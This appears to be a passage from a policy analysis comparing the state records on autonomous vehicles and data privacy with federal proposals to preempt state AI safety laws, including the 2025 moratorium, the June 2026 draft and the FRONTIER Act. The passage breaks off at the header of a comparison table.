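A more important difference for policy is that a car is in one state at a time, while developers generally release the same frontier model everywhere. Today's robotaxis operate only within set areas, so a company can offer freeway rides in Arizona but not in California, and researchers can compare the results. If Arizona's rules are too weak, most of the people at risk are on Arizona's roads. A state rule on training a frontier model, by contrast, can affect users in every state. Chatbot laws are closer to the vehicle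 case because companies can follow them state by state.

Vehicle companies also had a federal regulator throughout, NHTSA, which needed no new law to collect crash reports, open investigations and oversee recalls. After a Waymo car drove into floodwater in Texas in April 2026, the company recalled about 3,500 vehicles, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). No federal agency has comparable powers over frontier models. The vehicle record is therefore evidence that states can regulate a new technology alongside an established federal regulator, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if states had to regulate alone, or if Congress displaced their rules without making anyone else responsible for regulation.

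## The privacy law record

Congress has never passed a general privacy law, so states have written most of the rules on how companies handle personal data. The first wave of state laws dealt only with data breaches, in which personal information reaches somebody who should not have it, and every state eventually passed one. The second wave gave people broader rights over their data, but most states that passed these laws did not follow California's text.

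### Breach notification reaches every state

California enacted the first breach notification law in 2002, and it took effect in 2003. It requires businesses and state agencies to tell Californians when an unauthorized person has probably acquired their unencrypted personal data. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) quotes one of the law's sponsors, Joe Simitian, who credited its passage partly to "a spelling error, an afterthought, an unrelated concern with digital signatures".

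The law covers customers who live in California, wherever the company is. In early 2005, a data broker called ChoicePoint notified about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records. No other state required such notice, so officials elsewhere learned of the breach through California's law. They demanded to know whether their own residents were affected, and ChoicePoint eventually notified about 163,000 people across the country.

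The table combines Romanosky and colleagues' dates up to 2009 with later ones from Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*

| Year the law took effect | New states | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 1 | 1 |
| 2005 | 8 | 9 |
| 2006 | 19 | 28 |
| 2007 | 8 | 36 |
| 2008 | 6 | 42 |
| 2009 | 3 | 45 |
| 2011 | 1 | 46 |
| 2014 | 1 | 47 |
| 2017 | 1 | 48 |
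| 2018 | 2 | 50 |

This is close to the S-shaped curve that Gray described. Romanosky and colleagues found that the states with the most identity theft did not act sooner than the others, so local need does not explain the order in which states acted. Kesari (2024) reports in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* that some states used California's exact wording. Both findings suggest that states were responding to California and to each other, although national news about breaches also gave them all a reason to act at about the same time.

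### Did the laws reduce identity theft?

Romanosky and colleagues used the number of identity theft reports that victims in each state made to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) every six months from 2002 to 2009. They compared the change in states that had adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had not. They adjusted for income, unemployment, population, other fraud reports and laws that let people freeze their credit records.

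The published paper estimates that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1 percent on average. An earlier version gives 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.7 to 9.8 percent. At the average loss per victim, a 5.7 percent reduction would prevent about $87 million in losses a year. The effect is small partly because many identity thefts start with a lost wallet or stolen mail, which breach laws don't address.

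Later research is less encouraging. Vaaler and Greenwood found no fall in the number or size of data breaches from 2005 to 2019. Like Romanosky and colleagues, they found less identity theft in the early years, but they found no significant change over the whole period.

The dates in their list of laws may explain part of this. The list gives 2014 for Florida, 2012 for Connecticut and 2009 for Texas, while Romanosky and colleagues give 2005, 2006 and 2005. The later dates seem to belong to revised versions of the laws. If the analysis used those dates, it counted some states as having no law for years after they had one, which would make any real effect harder to detect.

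Kesari studied the laws' provisions separately instead of treating all the laws as one policy. He compared each state that adopted a provision with a mix of states without it, weighted to match the adopting state's identity theft rates before adoption.

| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify consumers | 3 to 5% lower |
| Right of consumers to sue | 3 to 5% lower |
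| Duty to notify a state regulator | About 10% lower |
| Notification rules that also cover encrypted data | About 10% lower |
| Duty to notify even when the company thinks harm is unlikely | About 5% higher |

Romanosky and colleagues had found that stricter laws worked no better than weaker ones. But they defined a strict law as one that covered all organizations, allowed private lawsuits and required notice even without likely harm. Their definition left out notice to regulators. Kesari estimated that two of the features they combined push theft reports in opposite directions, so the two studies may not conflict. The 5 percent rise could also mean that people who receive more notices report more thefts, not that they suffer more.

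Forty-five states had breach laws before Romanosky and colleagues published their results, so most states cannot have had good evidence that the laws worked when they passed them. The useful evidence came later, from differences between the states' versions. Kesari therefore thinks a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, because one that merely repeated the basic duty would add little and might stop states from finding better provisions. Vaaler and Greenwood draw the opposite conclusion from their own results and propose a national system with an expert body to set standards. Their study is evidence that state laws were disappointing, but it could not test whether a federal law would do better.

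The estimate for notifying regulators is the most relevant to AI, because the frontier safety laws also require incident reports to state officials. A regulator can investigate and compare cases, whereas someone who learns that their data was stolen may not know what to do. However, breach laws covered thousands of incidents, and frontier laws may cover very few.

### The template that most states chose

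California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, in June 2018. Legislators wrote it in a hurry to persuade a real estate developer, Alastair Mactaggart, to withdraw a stricter ballot measure. In 2020, voters approved another measure from Mactaggart that strengthened the law and created a state privacy agency.

Washington State legislators were meanwhile working on a different design, the Washington Privacy Act. It failed in 2019 and 2020, according to Robins Kaplan's *Prepare for Minn. Privacy Law to Catch Up to Calif., Wash* (2021), and again in 2021, largely because the two chambers could not agree on whether people should be able to sue. In Virginia, by contrast, the House received a bill with a similar framework on January 20, 2021, and both chambers had passed versions by February 5, with large majorities from both parties, as Inside Privacy's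 *Virginia Legislature Passes Comprehensive Privacy Law* reported.

| | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuits | Only for certain data breaches, with damages of at least $100 | None |
| What people can opt out of | Sale of their data, and sharing it for advertising based on their activity across different websites | Sale, targeted advertising, and profiling for important decisions |
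| Sensitive data | People can limit some uses | Companies need consent first |
| What counts as a sale | An exchange for money or anything else of value | An exchange for money |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and a privacy agency that can write rules | Attorney general only, after giving the company 30 days to fix the problem |

Virginia's privacy law is easier on companies overall than California's, mainly because of how Virginia enforces it. But it is stricter about sensitive data, which California generally lets companies use until a person objects.

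A few months later, Colorado passed a law that largely followed Virginia's, according to a summary by the Washington State Legislature. Utah and Connecticut passed laws in 2022, followed by eight more states in 2023, seven in 2024, and none in 2025. Oklahoma's governor signed a law in March 2026 after seven years of attempts, and Alabama's signed one in April, according to Perkins Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline Busy Spring Privacy Legislation* (2026).

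Alabama's comprehensive consumer privacy law brought the number of states with such laws to 22, or 21 without Florida, whose law applies mainly to companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Privacy World's *The Heart of Dixie Embraces Consumer Privacy* (2026) and Mayer Brown's *Alabama Enacts Comprehensive Consumer Data Privacy Law* (2026) both count Florida. The Mayer Brown article says that Alabama mostly follows the model dominant outside California. Alabama's legislature passed the bill 104–0 and 34–0 (DLA Piper, 2026). Democrats fully controlled Virginia's government when it passed its law, and Republicans fully controlled Alabama's, so both parties have adopted this model, though they divide over many newer policies.

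Later states changed the template as they adopted it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Anatomy of State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2024) found newer laws that limited what data companies may collect, protected teenagers and health data, and let people contest an unfavorable decision based on profiling. Alabama's law, by contrast, resembles Connecticut's but leaves out the duty to assess risky uses of data, according to Inside Privacy's *Alabama Enacts Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2026).

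### Who carried the template?

*Catalyzing Privacy Law* (Chander, Kaminski and McGeveran, 2021) argues that California, rather than Europe, prompted the sudden interest in privacy among American states. When California's law took effect in January 2020, many people credited the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had come into force in 2018. But Europe had regulated privacy strictly for more than two decades without prompting similar American laws, while over half the states considered broad privacy bills or set up task forces within about a year of California's enactment.

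"Catalyzing Privacy Law" argues that California's market power only partly explains the spread of privacy laws. It gives more weight to "networked norm entrepreneurs", people who promote a new standard through their contacts in many places. Mactaggart is a good example, since he held no public office when he forced California's legislature to act.

Chander and colleagues did most of this work before Virginia passed its law, so they could explain why states took up privacy but not which text they would choose. California's example prompted legislators to consider privacy bills, but most of them chose another state's bill as their model. Europe influenced the wording of state laws more than their timing. Virginia's law divides companies into "controllers" and "processors", as the GDPR does, and many state laws have rules on automated decisions that resemble a European rule.

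Industry lobbying most directly explains the choice of text. Microsoft publicly supported the Washington bill. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had greatly increased its political donations in Virginia and then drafted the bill that became the state's law. Companies that expected more privacy laws had good reason to offer legislators a version that didn't allow private lawsuits. Studies of model bills on other subjects have found that ready-made text also helps legislators with little staff.

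Minnesota legislators could see that they had a choice of models. In 2021, the state's House received a bill based on California's law and, weeks later, another based on the Washington framework. Minnesota did not enact a law until 2024, when it used the Washington framework but added its own protections.

Colorado, Utah and Connecticut could not have learned from the effects of Virginia's law, because they passed their own before it took effect in January 2023. But they could learn about the politics. Washington's bill had stalled for years in a dispute over whether to allow private lawsuits, while Virginia's, which did not allow them, had passed in weeks. This fits Shipan and Volden's point that legislators can immediately learn how to get a bill passed.

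Emulation explains less. Virginia had no special reputation in technology policy, yet states chose its text over that of California, which was larger and better known as a leader. Official endorsement did not help a rival template either. The Uniform Law Commission approved a model privacy law in 2021, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Uniform Law Commission Finalizes Model State Privacy Law*, but no state appears to have enacted it. Like the commission's model statute for self-driving cars, it arrived after states had begun passing their own laws.

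There is little sign that states competed with each other in the strict sense. As with the frontier laws, a company cannot escape Virginia's law by moving away. Legislators wanted businesses' approval mostly because businesses could block a bill, which they could have done even if no other state had existed. The best account is that California's law created the demand, companies supplied an alternative, and Virginia showed that the alternative could pass.

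### Why the federal bills failed

In July 2022, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act 53–2. The bill would have overridden most state privacy laws, with exceptions such as Illinois's law on fingerprints and face scans. It would also have let people sue in some cases. California's privacy agency opposed it. Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a California Democrat, objected that it did not guarantee the same protections as California's law and never brought it to a House floor vote. In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee responsible, thought its enforcement was too weak.

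Cantwell then helped write the American Privacy Rights Act of 2024, which also combined preemption with private lawsuits. A House subcommittee approved it, but the full committee canceled its meeting on the bill at the last moment in June, according to the Free State Foundation (2024). Preemption was only one of the problems, as House Republican leaders disliked the bill, including its provision for private lawsuits, and civil rights groups withdrew their support after the sponsors removed its rules against discrimination.

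Mondaq's *Here We Go Again* identifies preemption and private lawsuits as the two disputes that defeated each attempt at a federal privacy law. They are hard to settle separately because Democrats from states with strong laws want something in return for giving those laws up. The right to sue is an obvious candidate, but including it loses Republican and business support.

The latest bill, the SECURE Data Act, leaves out private lawsuits in an attempt to avoid the second dispute. Representative John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced it on April 21, 2026. It would apply the core of the state laws nationwide and replace them with a single federal standard, according to Paul, Weiss' *The SECURE Data Act* (2026). A House subcommittee held a hearing on June 3. LegiScan's *SECURE Data Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in committee at the end of August, and nothing appears to have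 happened since. Like the self-driving car bills, it will expire in January unless Congress passes it by then.

Supporters cited the spread of the state template as a reason to pass the bill. IANS's *US privacy bill triggers clash over AI and data* (2026) reported that Ashli Watts, president of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce, told the hearing that "the model is proven". The Reason Foundation's *The SECURE Data Act presents a uniform federal framework for digital privacy* (2026) argued that the bill would bring consistency while preserving the core protections that states had developed. One law would certainly be simpler for a company that already follows 20 similar ones.

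But the number of states with a law shows only that such a law can pass. Nobody at the hearing had to show that Virginia's approach protects people better than California's. In Callander and Harstad's model, a central government improves on the states' experiments by choosing the policy that worked. If it chooses the most common policy instead, it may just get the one that faced the least opposition.

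Opponents also dispute that the bill preserves the states' protections. EPIC's *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law. The SECURE Data Act Isn't It* calls it weaker than even the weakest state laws, while Mondaq places it around the middle. At either level, a federal ceiling would weaken the law in states such as California and Maryland. Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026) reported that Hawaii's consumer protection office also opposed the bill because it would limit the state's power to respond to new technologies. Hawaii has no comprehensive privacy law, so the office was objecting to losing the option of passing one.

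### Two federal laws that did pass

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, or HIPAA, led to national privacy rules for doctors, hospitals and health insurers. The rules override a contrary state law unless that law is "more stringent" in protecting privacy, so they set a minimum that states can exceed. For example, federal rules generally give a provider 30 days to hand over a patient's records, but California requires copies within 15 days, so a California hospital has to meet the shorter deadline.

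States kept passing health privacy laws after HIPAA. California added new penalties in 2008 after hospital workers looked through celebrities' records. Texas extended health privacy duties in 2011 to many organizations that HIPAA does not cover. In 2023, Washington and Nevada passed laws on health data held by apps and other businesses outside the federal rules. HIPAA does not let patients sue, but Connecticut's highest court held in 2014 that the law does not prevent them from suing for negligence under state law.

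HIPAA's federal floor may still have led states to do less. Most comprehensive state privacy laws exempt the data or the organizations that HIPAA covers, although HIPAA allows stricter state rules. This fits the prediction that a federal floor slows state lawmaking without stopping it.

By contrast, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 preempted California's ban on unwanted commercial email before it took effect. More than 30 states already had spam laws, and California had just passed one of the strictest. It would have banned advertising emails to people who had not agreed to receive them, and let recipients sue for $1,000 a message. The ban was due to start on January 1, 2004, but Congress passed CAN-SPAM in December with the same starting date.

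The federal law allows a company to email people until they opt out, and does not allow ordinary recipients to sue. It displaces state laws that specifically regulate commercial email, except where they prohibit "falsity or deception". It preserves general state laws, such as those on fraud and computer crime.

States used these exceptions to pass new laws. In 2004, California rewrote its law to let recipients sue over deceptive emails, and Florida passed a new law against such emails. Michigan and Utah created registries of children's email addresses and made it a crime to send certain adult advertising to the registered addresses. Utah defended its law in court as a computer crime law. No state could restore the rule that companies must ask people for permission before emailing them.

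Courts then had to decide how far the exception went. In *Omega World Travel v. Mummagraphics* (2006) and *Gordon v. Virtumundo* (2009), federal appeals courts held that it did not protect state claims over minor or technical errors. Even so, the federal ceiling did not give companies the complete uniformity they might have expected. In 2025, more than 20 years after the federal law passed, Washington's Supreme Court read the state's 1998 spam law to cover any false or misleading subject line, including one that misstates how long a sale will last. Many new lawsuits against retailers followed.

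Under HIPAA, states could build directly on the federal rule, while under CAN-SPAM they had to find a subject that the exceptions allowed. Two cases cannot show how much of this contrast the form of preemption caused, because health records and spam differ in many other ways. A federal AI law with a ceiling on frontier rules and an exception for children's safety would probably lead to more state laws written to fit the exception, as under CAN-SPAM.

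### Privacy laws that already cover AI

Most state privacy laws also regulate some uses of AI because they cover automated decisions or profiling in areas such as jobs, housing and credit (Kohler, *Technology Federalism*, 2025). They often require companies to disclose these uses, assess the risks and let people opt out. Kohler argues that these rules prepared the way for laws written specifically for AI. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists the new Oklahoma and Alabama privacy laws among the year's state AI laws. A federal privacy law that broadly barred stricter state rules could therefore displace state rules on AI even if Congress never passed an AI bill.

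The privacy record is also a reason to watch which frontier safety law other states copy. If the next ten states copied New York's law instead of Illinois's, the number of state laws would grow quickly, but only Illinois would require outside audits. Members of Congress could then present a national law without audits as the model most states had chosen. If that law also barred states from requiring more, it would end the only test of mandatory audits before anyone had seen the results.

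## What the federal orders and bills would displace

Since 2025, the White House and members of Congress have proposed measures ranging from a ban on nearly all state AI rules to a federal minimum that would leave stricter state rules in place. None of these proposals has become law.

### What a president can do alone

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He told the attorney general to form a task force to sue states, the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and agencies to look for grants they could withhold from states with such laws. He also told officials to recommend federal legislation that would preempt state laws in conflict with his administration's AI policy (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). The recommendation had to exempt child safety laws, but that exemption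 doesn't stop the task force from suing over them.

None of this changes state law, because the Supremacy Clause gives priority to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, and an executive order is none of these. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). An international court had ruled that the United States must reconsider the convictions of 51 Mexican citizens because police had not told them they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply, and Texas refused. The Court sided with Texas because Congress had never made the international ruling enforceable in American courts, and the president could not do so alone.

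A president can still direct federal agencies to use powers that Congress has given them. Trump asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. A valid federal regulation can do that, but Congress gave the FCC authority over communication by wire and radio, not over the safety of AI models. Since 2024, courts have decided how far an agency's authority extends without deferring to the agency's own reading of the statute.

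Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission for a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers. Such a statement shows companies how the agency reads the law, but it does not bind states or judges. Even if courts accepted the preemption argument, it would threaten laws about the content of a model's answers but have little bearing on a law that requires a safety plan.

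The threat to grants has a similar weakness. Under the order, states with onerous AI laws lose access to part of their federal broadband money, but only as far as federal law allows. Congress decides what conditions come with federal money, and an agency can add only those that a statute permits. In 1987 the Supreme Court upheld a law that tied highway money to states' drinking ages, partly because Congress had stated the condition clearly. Congress created the broadband program in 2021 without mentioning state AI laws, so a state that lost its money would have a good case. Even an unlawful threat could work, though, because a legislature might drop a bill rather than risk hundreds of millions of dollars on a lawsuit.

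### State laws that burden other states' businesses

The task force can also argue that a state AI law interferes with interstate commerce. Under a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts infer from Congress's power over interstate commerce that states may not unduly obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

The leading case is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens or born to mothers kept in them. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so the ban mostly affected farmers elsewhere. The pork producers who sued estimated that the ban would raise farmers' costs by about 9 percent. They argued that a state law is invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states.

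The Court rejected that argument. It read the clause as mainly forbidding discrimination against other states' businesses, and California's rule applied equally to its own farmers. The state frontier laws also treat local and outside developers alike. Many of the largest developers are in California, so it would be especially hard to show that SB 53 protects local companies from competition.

Courts can also strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Six justices in *Ross* wanted to keep this balancing test. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but the challenge failed because one of the five, Justice Barrett, believed judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against Californians' moral objections.

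AI developers would probably have more trouble proving a burden than the pork producers did. Writing and publishing a safety plan costs a large developer little compared with rebuilding a farm, and the three frontier laws are so similar that a developer that complies with one already meets most of the requirements of the others. A future state law that required developers to train models differently would be easier to challenge in court, particularly if another state required the opposite. Judges would still have to compare a known cost with a small and uncertain reduction in the risk of catastrophe.

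### The early court cases

The first prominent challenges relied mainly on other parts of the Constitution. In December 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued over California's AB 2013, which requires generative AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argued that the law forced it to speak and took its trade secrets without payment. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case went on.

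In April, xAI sued over Colorado's law on high-risk AI, and the Justice Department joined the case. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it required companies to guard against unintended racial disparities but exempted efforts to increase diversity. Colorado then replaced the law with a less demanding one, SB 189. The lawsuit was not the only reason for the change, since the legislature had already been reconsidering the law for more than a year.

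By early December 2026, no court appeared to have struck down any of the three frontier laws or held that the executive order itself displaced a state AI law.

### The moratorium and its successors

The broadest proposal was the moratorium that the House passed in May 2025 as part of the budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted general laws that treated AI like other technology, and laws meant to make AI easier to deploy. For example, a state could have sped up permits for an AI system but could not have required special safety tests for it.

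Under Senate rules, the budget bill could contain only provisions that affected federal spending or revenue, so senators turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money, which a state could in principle have refused. They also discussed a five-year compromise before the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The vote is good evidence that this version had lost its support, but not that 99 senators opposed every kind of preemption.

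Republican leaders tried again that autumn, circulating new language to block states from enforcing their AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach it to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes, but dropped the language in early December. Trump signed the executive order within days.

The White House framework of March 2026 was narrower. It recommended that Congress stop states from regulating AI development but leave general laws in place, such as those on fraud and child protection. It also recommended that states not penalize developers when somebody else uses their models to break the law. Depending on how Congress wrote this second recommendation into a bill, it could block some lawsuits by victims as well as safety rules.

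### The June 2026 draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that offered federal safety rules in exchange for preemption. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would cover existing laws and apply to small models as well as frontier models.

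The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment. This includes setting training goals, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States could still enforce general laws, common-law remedies, and laws on activities "upon or after" deployment.

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but "preempt" AB 2013 and part of SB 942, a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, video and audio. The draft's preemption clause doesn't make this distinction. States couldn't enforce any law it covers, whether or not Congress has copied parts of that law.

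The federal draft would also loosen some state requirements. As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, developers would have 15 days to report most incidents, as in California, so New York and Illinois would lose their 72-hour deadlines. Both states would also lose the filings in which large developers disclose their owners. In other respects, the draft is stricter than the state laws. Large developers would need an audit every six months from a federally licensed organization, and they would have to report some incidents even if nobody was harmed. State attorneys general could choose to receive audit reports and enforce the federal rules.

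Outside readers disagreed about how many other state laws the draft would displace. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says the draft would largely preserve state authority over deployment and consumer products. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt several laws that impose duties on developers, including the three frontier laws. Some commentators thought it would preempt only those three and later laws like them.

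In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) argues that judges would probably read the clause more broadly. No existing federal preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts have no direct precedent. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", but Bullock thinks courts would look at what a state law does, not only what it regulates by name. Under that reading, the draft would also displace a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material, Colorado's SB 189, and some California privacy rules on automated decisions.

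Bullock's main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris*. California had banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and argued that the ban regulated sales. The Supreme Court held that it regulated slaughterhouses, because otherwise any state could avoid preemption by banning the sale of whatever it did not want companies to make.

The comparison is useful but not decisive, because the meat law preempts any state rule on slaughterhouse operations that adds to the federal ones, while the June draft covers only laws that "specifically" regulate development. A judge would have to give "specifically" some effect. The draft's findings describe its purpose as preempting rules "specifically targeting" development, which also supports a narrower reading of the draft.

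A narrow reading of the preemption language could leave more state law in force than the sponsors intended. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a model, and AB 2013 requires a training data summary when a system becomes available to the public. California could argue that both rules regulate activities "upon" deployment. That argument conflicts with the explanation from Trahan's office, but courts give more weight to a statute's words than to its sponsors' summaries.

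The draft would also displace some ordinary tort law. It would protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. Seriously injured victims, and the families of those killed, could sue an auditor only for willful misconduct, which would not include conduct that met the auditor's legal obligations. The clause that preserves common-law remedies would not help victims, because it limits only the section on state AI laws, and the immunity is in the section on auditors.

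Both the preemption clause and the audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. States would get their authority back just as the federal audits ended, so there could be a gap before any state had audits running again.

### Why training a chatbot is both development and use

Suppose a state prohibits companion chatbots from giving advice on self-harm more than once in every 10,000 conversations about the subject. A company's model gives such advice once in 1,000, but the company adds a filter that catches 90 percent of it. The chatbot now meets the limit without any change to the model, so the law looks like a rule about use.

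If the limit is one in 100,000, that filter isn't good enough. The company could retrain the model to give harmful advice a tenth as often, and the law would then affect development. Or it could buy a filter that catches 99 percent of the harmful advice, which would meet the new limit without retraining. So the same law might regulate development one year and only the model's use the next, because someone had invented a better filter.

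The June draft does not resolve this. The law would survive as a rule about chatbots offered to the public if judges looked only at what it regulates by name, but it might not if they considered how companies could realistically comply. Bullock considers many child safety laws similarly uncertain, including Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act. These laws apply to the companies that operate chatbots, but those companies may be able to comply only by changing the model's training.

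Many businesses fine-tune a model that someone else trained, adjusting it for their own product. The draft also counts this as development and treats the business as the developer of the adjusted model. It could therefore preempt a state rule on how therapy apps train their chatbots, even though the state already regulates therapists and the app company never built a model from scratch.

Companies also keep training models after releasing them. The draft defines development as work before deployment but has no rule for deciding when an updated model becomes a new one, so an update to a chatbot already in use could count as either development or deployment. If the update creates a new model, the company is developing it until the new version goes live. If it is still the same model, the company has already deployed it, and states can regulate the update.

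A state could reduce the risk by regulating results or warnings and leaving the method of compliance to the company. It could safely require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine, because a company can display that notice without changing the model. Requiring a company to remove certain material from its training data would still carry the risk.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill on July 23, 2026, with two other Republicans and two other Democrats. They had narrowed the preemption clause in response to criticism. The advocacy group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, backed the new bill, according to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”* from Trahan's office.

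The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) limits state laws by subject instead of by whether they govern AI development or use. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure, outside audits or incident reports, where these relate to catastrophic risk. The bill preserves general laws, laws protecting minors, and rules on a state's own use of AI. It also preserves rules on how other businesses and people use AI, unless they impose duties on developers.

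This removes most of the chatbot problem. A rule against self-harm advice doesn't concern catastrophic risk, so it stays in force even if a company has to retrain its model to comply. AB 2013 probably stays in force too, because it requires developers to describe their training data for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk.

The word "new" creates another problem, because the bill does not define it. It could have at least three meanings:

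- Obligations that a state adopts after the federal law passes. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 would all survive.
- Obligations that go beyond the federal ones. States could keep rules that match federal law, but New York and Illinois would lose any deadline shorter than the federal one.
- Any obligation that a state law creates. All three frontier laws would lose their main provisions.

The sponsors seem to intend the last of these. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office describes the clause as "aimed at" statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States also could not "adopt or enforce" the forbidden obligations, and "enforce" would add little if the clause applied only to future laws. But a judge might ask why Congress included "new" if it meant every obligation. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes the federal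 framework as taking precedence over "new state laws", which fits the first meaning better.

If the sponsors' reading is right, the states would lose some rules before federal ones took their place. Large developers would have a year after the bill became law to publish safety frameworks and arrange their first compliance audits, but the preemption clause has no such delay. The bill would displace state rules on fewer subjects than the June draft, but its preemption clause has no end date.

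Under the FRONTIER Act, some frontier developers would be subject to neither California's heaviest duties nor the federal equivalent. California's duties start at $500 million in yearly revenue, while the federal ones apply to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $900 million in AI spending over three years has to publish a safety framework in California. The act would not require this framework and would prevent California from requiring it. Conversely, a developer with $2 billion in spending and revenue between $50 million and $500 million could owe a federal framework that California does not require.

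The federal bill would make any "loss of control" of a frontier model a reportable incident, whereas California's law counts one only if it causes death or injury. Under the bill, a developer would probably have to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, so in this case the federal rule would be stricter than the state rules it displaced.

The bill also doesn't list whistleblower protection among the subjects it preempts, so the rules in California and Illinois should survive. The ownership filings required in New York and Illinois probably would too, because they disclose who controls a company, not how it manages catastrophic risk.

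New York's original bill would have banned the release of dangerous models. The June draft would clearly have displaced that ban, because it counts the decision about whether a model is safe enough to deploy as development. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause would stop a state from requiring a developer to publish its test results, but, surprisingly, its wording would not stop the state from banning a model that failed the tests. A court might still find that such a ban obstructed the federal scheme. The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and developers would argue that Congress wanted that decision made in one place.

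The same provision would limit what a president can do alone by making these emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using an advanced Anthropic model, which in practice made the company withdraw it from everyone. Bullock calls the legal authority for this potentially questionable. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials restricting a model on those grounds would have to make written findings, give the developer a chance to be heard, and eventually defend the order in court.

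Congressman Jay Obernolte's office promised "a uniform national standard" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would come close to that for catastrophic risk disclosures, audits and incident reports, unless the word "new" turns out to protect existing state laws. Developers would still face different rules in different states on other subjects. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, with no later action by early September.

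### The turn to floors

News of a Senate draft followed in September. On November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won control of both chambers, Trahan proposed revisions that would let states keep stricter laws. Another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, would do the same, according to its outline. The election probably helped these proposals, since House Democrats will no longer need Republican support to bring a bill to a vote. A bill setting a federal minimum would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

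If federal law sets a floor, courts may have to decide whether a state law is stricter. Suppose federal law requires developers to report a wide range of incidents within 15 days, and Illinois requires them to report a shorter list within 72 hours. A court that compared the two laws as a whole might decide that Illinois's law is weaker because it covers less. If the court compared them one provision at a time, a developer would report incidents on both lists within 72 hours and the rest within 15 days. Congress could settle this by stating that a state rule survives whenever a developer can comply with both it and the federal rule.

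Illinois would require a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework. A federal audit could happen more often and examine whether the framework is adequate, but give the auditor less access to internal documents. Neither audit would be stricter in every respect, so a company might have to pay for both unless one auditor could do the work for both governments.

A floor also doesn't automatically protect state laws from the dormant Commerce Clause. Congress can allow states to burden interstate commerce, but it has to make that intention unmistakably clear. In *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982), the state wanted to keep cheap hydroelectric power for its own residents and relied on a savings clause in federal law that preserved state authority over electricity exports. The Supreme Court held that the clause only kept the federal statute from displacing valid state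 laws and did not authorize discrimination against other states. To protect stricter state AI laws from both preemption and dormant Commerce Clause challenges, Congress has to authorize them as well as say that it isn't preempting them.

### Six state laws under each text

The table shows what would be displaced if courts adopt the sponsors' reading of the FRONTIER Act. The chatbot law is hypothetical and sets safety standards for users of all ages. The executive order is left out because it does not displace any of these laws by itself.

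| State law | 2025 moratorium, House text | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
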